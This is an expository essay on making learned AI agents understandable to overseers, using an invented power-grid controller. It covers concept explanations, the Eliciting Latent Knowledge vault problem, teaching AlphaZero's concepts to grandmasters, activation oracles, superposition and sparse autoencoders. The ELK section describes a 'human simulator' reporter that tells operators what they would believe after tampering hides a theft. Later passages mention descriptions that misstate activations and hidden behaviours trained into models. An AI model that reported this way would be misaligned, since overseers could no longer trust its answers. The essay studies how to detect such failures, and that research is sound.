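These were favourable conditions, because the classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average and the researchers had made sure that their list for *Montezuma's Revenge* covered the failures they would ask about. The *Sokoban* result is more encouraging, because people who knew nothing about the research supplied the concepts the system needed.

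When a foil failed, 19 of 20 participants in a user study preferred being told the missing precondition to being told only which action had failed. For foils that cost too much, Sreedharan and colleagues report in one place that 16 of 20 preferred the concept-based explanation and in another that 14 did. Only the higher figure would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Participants rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at about 3.5 out of 5 for failures and 3.2 for costs.

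In the second part, 48 students played a version of *Sokoban* in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. Those who pushed too early saw either the missing precondition in words or a saliency map that highlighted an area including the switch, and then had to start again. On average, the group that got words finished in 44 seconds and the group that got maps finished in 134 seconds.

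This is direct evidence that words can work better than raw data, although one short phrase revealed the solution to this game. The students were also learning to do the task themselves. The study didn't test whether they could judge if an agent was doing it properly, as an overseer must.

### A wrong answer in the right words

A system with a poor vocabulary may give a wrong explanation before it detects that a concept is missing. Suppose again that nobody has listed the concept about demand, and that the system simulates opening West–North only a few times. By chance, all the successes fall on warm evenings, when demand is low. The vocabulary includes "warm evening", so the system reports to the operator that West–North can open only in warm weather.

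The confidence calculation does not prevent this. If half of all evenings are warm and the classifier is right 90% of the time, five such successes give "warm evening" the same probability of 0.95. One success on a cold evening would cast doubt on the answer, and a few more would lead the system to report that it needed another concept. More simulations therefore help, especially those in which concepts that usually occur together appear separately.

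Users may not catch the mistake, because the explanation uses only their own concepts. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such explanations can easily reinforce a user's existing beliefs about the task. An operator who suspects that cold weather causes trouble on the grid would find this one convincing. Kambhampati and colleagues see a similar danger when machines interpret people, since a machine may use its existing concepts to explain instructions that require a new one. They suggest that the machine should always treat its interpretation as somewhat uncertain.

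A correct answer from this method may still not be a faithful explanation. The system shows why the foil would have been worse in the agent's model of the task, and it assumes that the agent chose its plan by reasoning soundly with that model. Suppose the grid controller really opened the tie because the evening was cold. The operator would still hear that West–North can open only when demand is at or below 160 MW, which is true of the grid but doesn't reveal that the controller responds to temperature. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people could place undeserved trust in an agent in such cases.

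Engineers could get evidence about the decision itself by linking the concepts to the controller's internal numbers and suppressing those numbers in experiments. The results would still be only as good as the link between a word such as "overloaded" and the numbers meant to represent it.

### Translating between two models of the world

Grounding becomes harder when the machine's model of the world is very different from a person's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, explores this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the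 camera showing a fake.

To predict the fake image correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from those calculations. People can provide training answers only for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly:

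- A direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human concepts and answers from them.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer.

They give different answers only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the data better.

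The same thing could happen on the invented grid if, before the agent opened the tie, the South–City meter stuck at 150 MW while the line carried 180. The other meters would show 120 MW reaching South from West and 60 MW arriving over the tie, so a good predictor could represent the true flow. A busy operator who looked only at the faulty meter would see no overload. Asked whether South–City was overloaded, the direct translator would answer yes and the human simulator would answer no.

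Preferring the simpler reporter may not solve the problem, Christiano and colleagues argue. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, but the dictionary a translator needs to convert the predictor's terms into human ones may be longer. Suppose the predictor represents the vault by what occupies each point in space. To find the diamond, the translator has to search those points and convert the result into "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". If the predictor works with atoms or physical fields instead, the translator needs more conversions. The human simulator doesn't grow in this way because its size depends on the human model, so with a large enough predictor it becomes the simpler of the two.

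They consider it more promising to penalise computing time, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But they also describe a case in which simulating the person takes so little computing time that the penalty would favour it over translation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could satisfy this by using that state to choose randomly among the stories that fit what people can see.

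All this is worst-case reasoning. Each counterexample shows that a training method could produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is, and Christiano and colleagues use greatly simplified models of both the machine and the person. In 2021 they saw no sign that the problem was insoluble, but they couldn't tell whether matching the two sets of concepts made up 5% or 50% of what remained to be solved.

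A grid company is in a better position than the vault's owner because its engineers can simulate a faulty meter, record the true flows, and train or test the reporter on those flows instead of on what an operator would believe. They can't do this for faults and conditions that their simulator doesn't cover.

### Do networks arrive at human concepts anyway?

Translation would be easier if capable networks and people tended to organise the world in the same way. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

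Much of the evidence comes from counting shared neighbours. Suppose researchers have 1,001 captioned pictures. For each picture, they find the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly to it. They do the same for the captions with a language model, then count how many of the ten match. Unrelated models would share about 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grew as models became more capable.

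Other measures can exaggerate agreement because they compare the whole arrangement of the representations, including the distances between them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wider networks score higher on such measures even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

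Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairings of pictures and captions and measuring how high the scores still were. After this correction, the trend towards global agreement largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were near each other, but not on how far apart they were.

The question of global agreement is still open. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correction itself can remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers. For one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When the team compared fixed layers instead, global agreement kept its trend with model size.

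The evidence is more limited for grid controllers. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have studied convergence in vision and language, but hardly at all in models that predict how actions change the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a shared picture of reality if they have no criterion for what a representation is about.

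Networks can also agree with each other without agreeing with people, and agreeing on which cases are neighbours doesn't settle what a word means. Suppose the agent and the operator both arrange evenings by demand. Each evening would have the same neighbours in both arrangements, so a researcher would measure a perfect overlap. The agent could still apply "secure" up to 320 MW and the operator only up to 160 MW. If convergence is real, engineers may need fewer examples to ground each word, but they will still need to check the cases near its boundary.

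## Can people learn the concepts that only the machine has?

An agent that is better at a job than people are may sort situations in a way nobody has a word for, and then a vocabulary supplied by people can't fully explain its decisions. Suppose the grid agent has learned a pattern across all five flows that usually appears a few minutes before a line fails, and it opens the tie whenever the pattern appears. Sreedharan and colleagues' system would ask the operator for a new concept, but the operator has never noticed the pattern either. Somebody would have to extract the concept from the agent and teach it to people.

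### Michie's three criteria

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) restates three criteria for machine learning that Michie proposed in 1988. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must teach people what it has learned, so that they do the task better than people who only studied the same data.

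Most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion. A grid agent that printed out its rules would meet the strong one even if no operator could use them. The ultra-strong criterion is harder because it needs a comparison between two groups of people:

Effect of an explanation = average score with the explanation − average score from the examples alone

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first documented test of this, with 43 cognitive science students who could read Prolog, a logic programming language. The students had to work out when substances in an invented chemistry were "exothermic". Of the 22 who first looked for the rule themselves, 13 wrote something down and one got it right. The 21 who didn't find the rule averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw the rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples, their average rose to 5.24.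 The remaining 21 students, who saw the rules straight away, averaged 4.33, so practice doesn't explain the gain.

However, the hidden rule was "grandparent", with chemical links in place of mothers and fathers. The students showed that they could use a rule they had failed to find, but they didn't have to learn a category that no human had ever used.

In a companion experiment, 78 students read rules for family relations, and some saw meaningless labels instead of the usual words. Students who could name the relation a rule described answered more questions about it correctly. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 out of 7, while those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. Naming the relation may have helped them answer, or they may have been able to name it because they already understood the rule.

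The same experiment tested whether an extra concept makes rules easier to follow. Defining "great-grandparent" takes eight rules using only "mother" and "father", but three if the rules can also use "parent". The shorter version helped marginally, and only in the hardest condition.

### When explanations leave people worse off

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) found that a machine's explanation can also do harm. The study used the Island Game, in which two players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands. The winner is the first to hold a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game is noughts and crosses in disguise. The team had already tried ordinary noughts and crosses on three groups and found no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well.

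A program learned to win and expressed its strategy in terms of "pairs". A player has a pair when they hold two of the three places in a winning line and the third is empty. To win in two moves, for example, a player makes a move that gives them two pairs and the opponent none, since the opponent can block only one.

The main comparison covered 58 people recruited online whose first scores were middling. All practised on nine positions and saw the right answers, but only half also saw explanations in words and pictures. When the win was one move away, the explanations made no clear difference. At two moves, people who had seen the explanations did better than those who had not (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in 100). At three moves, their performance fell after they saw the explanations (p = 0.005).

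Ai and colleagues propose two bounds to account for this. The first limits how complicated a rule set can be. They assume that a learner searches among possible rule sets, and they count the possibilities as

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

where n is the number of rules, m the number of templates a rule can follow, p the number of basic concepts and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. In this game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra rule multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million and seven give about 34 billion. Judging by how participants described their strategies, the team put the limit at two rules for people recruited online and four for students. The strategy for winning in three moves needs seven.

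The second bound is that applying the explanation must take less mental work than solving the problem directly. Mental work is estimated by counting the symbols a person has to process. A win in one move is easy to find by looking, so a rule for finding it saves no effort.

The general idea is plausible, but the numbers are shaky. Ai and colleagues estimated the first limit from the same trials they used to test it, and their performance analysis included only nine students, two of whom taught themselves. Still, the result suggests that a complete explanation is not necessarily a good one. Seven interlocking rules might describe the grid agent with complete accuracy and still leave operators worse at predicting its actions than if they had just watched it work.

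Teaching in stages may overcome part of the problem. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), people with no programming background learned to merge two ordered lists and to sort an unordered one. They understood more when the easier task, merging, came first. Some also rediscovered the strategy of splitting a problem into parts and combining the solutions.

Experts wrote the explanation templates for these trials by hand, which is slow. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write the explanations instead, for a task close to a control engineer's job. Participants had to choose the most informative first test for finding a fault in a circuit. With eight possible fault locations, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while a test that splits them one and seven provides about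 0.54 bits.

Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 taught themselves, 62 read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference on circuits or on two related tasks. In a later, exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations raised scores on circuits by about one standard deviation, while the language models' explanations had no effect. Yet language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above hand-made templates that had worked in earlier trials. A grid company that used such ratings to choose its training material could easily pick the worse version.

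### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

These experiments all taught concepts that people could already express. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that only the machine had in AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess system, which became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on, use to solve a task, and state without irrelevant information. They assume that AlphaZero's network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, the numbers that a layer produces while processing a position. This assumption has worked well in other networks, but a search based on it would miss any concept stored in a more complicated form.

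To find a direction, they used AlphaZero's habit of searching ahead. From a given position it examines many possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the chosen line, z⁺, with those along rejected lines, z⁻. They then looked for a sparse vector v, one made up mostly of zeros, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

The inequality required the concept to be at least as strong throughout the chosen line as in the alternatives, and it was reversed for plans that avoid something. Suppose a layer had only three numbers instead of 16,384, and the chosen line gave (2, 5, 1) where a rejected line gave (2, 1, 3). The vector (0, 1, 0) would score them 5 and 1, so the second number could be the reason for the choice.

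The researchers checked the method on themes that chess players already have names for. The vectors ranked unseen examples correctly about 92% of the time for one set of strategic themes and about 76% of the time for a set of concepts from another chess program. Strengthening a theme's vector inside the network also made AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses the vector rather than merely containing it. The researchers reported this test only for the human themes.

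Most of the new vectors were useless, so the team filtered them. They first restricted the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these probably involved something it had learned late. Then they tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the finished version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

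The last filter was for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could always rebuild its vector more accurately than the human ones. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. "Novel" here means poorly represented in recorded human games, so a grandmaster might already know the idea.

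Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous, and the percentages correspond to these counts:

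| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, where it provoked a black pawn into advancing, and then brought it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. The grandmaster called the idea clever. He or she found none of four such plans before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying its lines but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards.

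This is a better outcome than in 1977, when two International Masters could learn nothing from a table of perfect moves. But the four grandmasters' combined score only rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth improved by just one puzzle. The later puzzles may also have been easier, since difficulty varied.

The more serious weakness is the lack of a human control group. Schut and colleagues compared their machine student with one trained on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. Studying any dozen of AlphaZero's solutions might help a grandmaster guess its next moves, so the experiment doesn't meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The grandmasters' lesson resembled what the self-taught groups got in the other trials, which was examples with the right answers. The grandmasters also got AlphaZero's calculations, but nobody told them what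 the concept was. The team could describe a concept only loosely, by its links to familiar ones such as space or king safety, and deliberately relied on the players' ability to generalise from examples.

### Inventing a word

A person who has learned a concept from examples still has no word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words for such concepts. They concede that a long enough description in existing words might express any of them, but a word is easier to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they talked about one, and they couldn't form a word like "houseboat".

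A new word also helps people avoid assuming too much. If researchers find something in a network that roughly tracks sentiment and call it "sentiment", they will tend to expect it to match the human idea. With a label such as "secure-A", the grid operator would have known that the agent's "secure" might not have the usual meaning.

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate the idea on Gemma, a Google language model. A language model represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up before doing anything else. They add a word w to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, E_w. Each training example has a prompt x that contains the new word, a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. Training looks for

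the E_w that minimises the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

where the loss L falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. Everything else in the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the word. This would suit an agent that has already passed an audit.

Their first word replaces "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". In their test, Gemma never met the length limits with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word. They use a second word to ask for varied answers. They tested it by having Gemma repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9, only one of which was correct. Random guessing finds the correct number within 10 tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always says 5 or 7, so it finds the correct number only about 20% of the time, even with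 100 tries. The new word raised its chances substantially.

The first two words teach human concepts to the machine, while the third teaches people one of the machine's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers out of 5, then trained a word on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good", Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely not "good", it refused, writing that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest, so the word had captured something about how Gemma scores answers. The effect was modest, with average scores of 3.8 for "good" requests and 3.2 for not "good" ones.

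People still have to work out what such a word means by trying it. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) has the model define its new words itself. These definitions need testing, because a model can write a plausible definition for any word. An engineer could replace the word with its definition in the prompt and check whether the model behaves the same way. Even if it does, the definition may be less clear to people than to the model.

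### Translating activations into sentences

Other researchers train a language model to describe activations in ordinary English instead of new words. This differs from asking an agent for its reasons, because the describing model receives the numbers that were inside the agent when it made its decision.

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the describing model, called an oracle, answers questions about the target model's activations. Researchers copy activations from one layer of the target and write a prompt with a placeholder for each one, followed by a question in English. They then rescale the activations to a consistent size and insert them at the placeholders. If the grid agent ran on a language model, an engineer could copy its activations from 19:42 and ask the oracle whether they contained anything about the cold.

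Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, avoid this requirement by using two models. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that a verbaliser turns the activations into a description, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training the pair minimises the difference between the original and recovered activations. A description that omits too much therefore scores badly, and nobody has to know the right description in advance.

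However, a description can score well and still be false. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "storm approaching" whenever the grid agent's activations indicated a cold evening. The reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase back into the right activations, and the pair would score well even though the description was false. Something like this may happen in practice, since *From Correlation to Cause* reports that these descriptions make false claims about the text the model has read, and that further training doesn't reduce the rate of false claims.

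Researchers therefore also test whether the descriptions reveal facts that the researchers already know. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains a verbaliser on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, an open model, through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. One test uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The writer's first language helps a model predict the next word, but the model seldom mentions it. Guessing would be right about 11% of the time if the nine languages were equally common, so a verbaliser would have to do clearly better than that to show that it reads the activations.

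In a harder test, researchers train a secret into the target model and keep it out of every conversation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that these are the only cases in which someone who reads activations can learn more than someone who reads the transcript. It also points out that the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two share the same expectations about the world. The work doesn't yet separate what the verbaliser reads in the activations from what it fills in from those expectations. A verbaliser might write that the grid agent was relieving an overload simply because that is the usual reason for opening a tie.

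Errors of omission are harder to notice. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and finds that oracles have blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle answers that the agent wasn't responding to temperature, the oracle may have a blind spot for temperature. Asking the oracle how sure it is may not help, because language models usually overstate their confidence unless they have had special training (*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, 2026).

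All these methods also translate into existing English, so they can report an unfamiliar concept only by describing it at length or using the nearest familiar word. An accurate description may also fail to explain the decision, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects in its title. Even if the agent's activations represent the cold, that doesn't prove the cold made it open the tie, and the engineer would still have to test that by experiment. For now, these descriptions are most useful to investigators looking for something to test, and an operator with a few minutes to act shouldn't rely on them.

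### Teaching it again

Chess is an unusually good setting for teaching people a machine's concepts. The students were among the best players in the world, could study each puzzle at length, and could immediately check their answers with a chess program. In a control room, by contrast, staff work in shifts, some leave, and dangerous situations may come up only once in several years.

Suppose the grid company wants to teach its 24 operators six of the agent's concepts, each through four past situations that take half an hour to study. The training would take 288 hours in total. If the company retrains the agent every three months and has to repeat the lessons each time, the total is 1,152 hours a year, or roughly two-thirds of one full-time employee's working hours. That would be a reasonable amount of time if the lessons worked, but the company would first have to find concepts worth teaching,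 and AlphaZero's developers discarded more than 98% of their candidates.

Retraining can also subtly change what a concept's name refers to. A concept vector or an invented word belongs to one version of one network, so engineers have to find or train it again for the next version. If they attach the old name to something slightly different, operators who learned the old meaning would have no reason to suspect the change. To check for this, the company could keep the situations it used for teaching, along with some borderline cases, and test whether the new version ranks them in the same order by that concept.

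How long this learning stays useful depends on what the concept describes. If the pattern in the five flows does precede line failures, it is a fact about the grid, and engineers can confirm it from old records, put it in the training manual and use it after the agent is retired. Similarly, if a diagnostic system found an early sign of a disease, doctors could check it against what later happened to patients and teach it to each other without the system. A concept that describes only the agent's behavior, such as its response to cold evenings, may not apply to the next version, so it makes more sense to teach it to the few engineers and auditors who examine each version than to everyone on shift.

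In either case, the company can apply Michie's criterion before it deploys anything. It can give half the operators in a group the explanations and the other half only the recorded cases, then test both halves on situations they haven't seen. The trials so far suggest that some explanations will fail and a few will do harm, and that neither the engineers who wrote them nor a language model can reliably tell which.

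## Why are compact learned representations hard to explain?

An agent's concepts are hard to teach partly because of how the agent stores its knowledge. Michie and Johnston placed problem-solving programs on a scale. At one end, a program looks up answers computed in advance, which takes a huge memory and hardly any calculation. At the other, a small program stores almost nothing and works out each answer by searching through possible futures. Michie and Johnston argued that people can follow only the programs in a narrow band between these ends, called the "human window", where a program needs about as much memory and calculation as a person can manage.

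The table of chess endings used to defeat two masters in 1977 relies too heavily on look-up. Thompson's program filled it by working backwards through the possible positions. The table contains only the resulting moves, so it lacks the information about goals, risks and plans needed to explain them.

A program that searches produces too much information for a person to follow. Thompson's chess program Belle examined several million future positions before each move and could beat 499 out of 500 players. Such a program can print its whole search, but Michie and Johnston estimated that people make only about 18 mental discriminations per second. At that rate, a person would need more than 15 hours to go through a million positions to understand a single move.

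A shorter program isn't necessarily clearer. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Thompson's table has low Kolmogorov complexity because a few pages of code containing the rules of chess and the backward search could regenerate all four million entries. The masters could have read those pages and still not known why the table's moves kept separating the king from the rook.

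Later programs were designed to fall within the window. Ai and colleagues mention one that learned perfect play for chess positions near the end of the game. It limited the number of rules per concept because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

A neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each output and draws on millions or billions of stored weights, so it is closer to look-up than to search. Unlike an entry in Thompson's table, which anyone can read, a single weight usually means nothing by itself, because training has combined what the network learned from many examples in the same numbers.

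### Rules that lost their reasons

A compact representation of knowledge can leave out the reasons for it, even when every line is in plain English. By April 1975, a few months after joining the MYCIN project, William Clancey had written an essay about why one of its rules was so hard to understand. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that the rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under seven. Tetracycline can permanently stain teeth that are still forming, but the rule went straight from the patient's age to the prescription, which was all MYCIN needed to get the answer right.

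Clancey later built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach students, and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations helped them. He concluded in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) that the rules were condensed from models of disease that the program didn't contain. Even the order of a rule's conditions could depend on unwritten knowledge. For example, a rule might check that a patient is an adult before asking about alcoholism, just to avoid asking that question about a young child. The rule wouldn't show that the first condition was there for this reason and not a medical one.

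The reasons missing from a rule matter most in unusual cases. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that experts can break a rule because they can reason about its justification. A physician who knows that young children aren't given tetracycline because it can stain their developing teeth might still give it to a five-year-old with a deadly infection if no other drug would work. Someone who has only the rule can't tell when an exception makes sense.

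In the same year, William Swartout described a similar problem in a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. Its programmers had used medical reasoning to write the code, but the code didn't contain that reasoning. To solve this, he had software generate the program from an explicit medical model and record how it did so.

A readable grid agent could have the same weakness. Suppose one of its rules is "if any line carries more than 160 MW and demand is below 320 MW, open the tie". The second threshold is 320 MW because there are two routes that can each carry 160 MW. If the company upgraded every line to 200 MW, the thresholds would have to change to 200 and 400 MW, but an engineer couldn't learn that from the rule.

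### Five features in two numbers

Neural networks may also use the same neurons to represent several features. A feature is anything that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that if each neuron represented one feature, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 features. Superposition gets around this limit by encoding more features than there are dimensions (here, neurons) and letting them overlap.

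Suppose part of the grid controller must track five features using only two numbers. Two numbers describe a point on a flat sheet, so the controller can give each feature its own direction, with 72 degrees between neighbours. Whenever a feature is active, the controller adds an arrow of length 1 in that feature's direction. To read a feature, it measures how far the combined arrow extends in the feature's direction. If only one feature is active, the result is the cosine of the angle between that feature's direction and the direction being read.

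| Feature | Direction | Reading during a storm | Reading when the gas plant also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0° | 1.000 | 0.191 |
| South–City overloaded | 72° | 0.309 | 0.618 |
| Gas plant failed | 144° | −0.809 | 0.191 |
| Night | 216° | −0.809 | −0.500 |
| Cold | 288° | 0.309 | −0.500 |

The code works during a storm if the controller ignores every reading below 0.5. The storm produces a reading of 0.309 for each neighbouring feature, so only the storm's own reading is left.

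If the gas plant fails during the storm, both neighbours of "South–City overloaded" are active. Each adds 0.309 to the overload reading, for a total of 0.618, so the controller detects an overload that doesn't exist. The storm and the plant failure also partly cancel each other, which reduces each reading to 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, so the controller misses both. The two arrows add up to exactly the same point as an overload of strength 0.618, so a different threshold wouldn't help. Five of the ten possible pairs of features cause this error.

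The code is still worth using if the features are rarely active. If each is active 20% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in more than a quarter of readings. If each is active 1% of the time, this happens only about once in 1,000 readings. Training can therefore leave errors in combinations that almost never came up, and an accident may well involve such a combination.

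The overlap also makes single neurons hard to label. If the controller's two numbers were the outputs of two neurons, one might respond strongly to storms, weakly to cold and overloads, and negatively to the other two features. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or under 2%.

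### Unpacking the code

The usual tool for separating overlapping features is a sparse autoencoder, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied to language models in 2023. It is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the first network has dimensions. For each set of activations x, it looks for a few directions d₁, d₂ and so on, with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, that add up to x. Training minimises

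‖x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second penalises the use of many directions, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as finding such features, then tracing the circuits through which they interact to produce an output.

With the right five directions, the dictionary would describe a storm as "storm, strength 1". If the gas plant also failed, the description would become "South–City overloaded, strength 0.618", because one weak feature incurs a smaller penalty than two strong ones. That would misdescribe the grid but accurately reflect the controller, which represents a storm with a gas plant failure the same way as an overload of that strength. An investigator could use the description to learn why the agent opened the tie.

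Real dictionaries rebuild activations imperfectly. One test is to replace a language model's activations with the dictionary's version and measure how well the model then predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a single layer usually made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Tracing a circuit means replacing several layers, which can make predictions even worse. Newer dictionaries may do better, but Bushnaq warned that even a dictionary with a near-perfect score could be missing half the features or more, because leaving them out might raise the prediction error only slightly.

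It is also unclear how many features a dictionary should have. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe how a "scientist" feature in a small dictionary splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one. They want methods that put a limit on how much the discarded detail could matter, which current methods don't do. Dictionaries also work only if features are directions and few are active at once. A feature stored in some other form may not appear in the dictionary at all.

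### The dispute over neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had stopped using neurons to explain models too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. An auditor who can use the neurons directly doesn't have to worry about what the autoencoder has left out.

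In October, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish the view that neurons are tangled, but he now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

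Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated ideas grew outwards from one idea during training. One started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. The best-known polysemantic neuron, from the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now believes it detects a V shape that they share, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, using the same data and the same number of neurons. The share of readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

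*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

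Anthropic's researchers also tried using neurons in safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into models.

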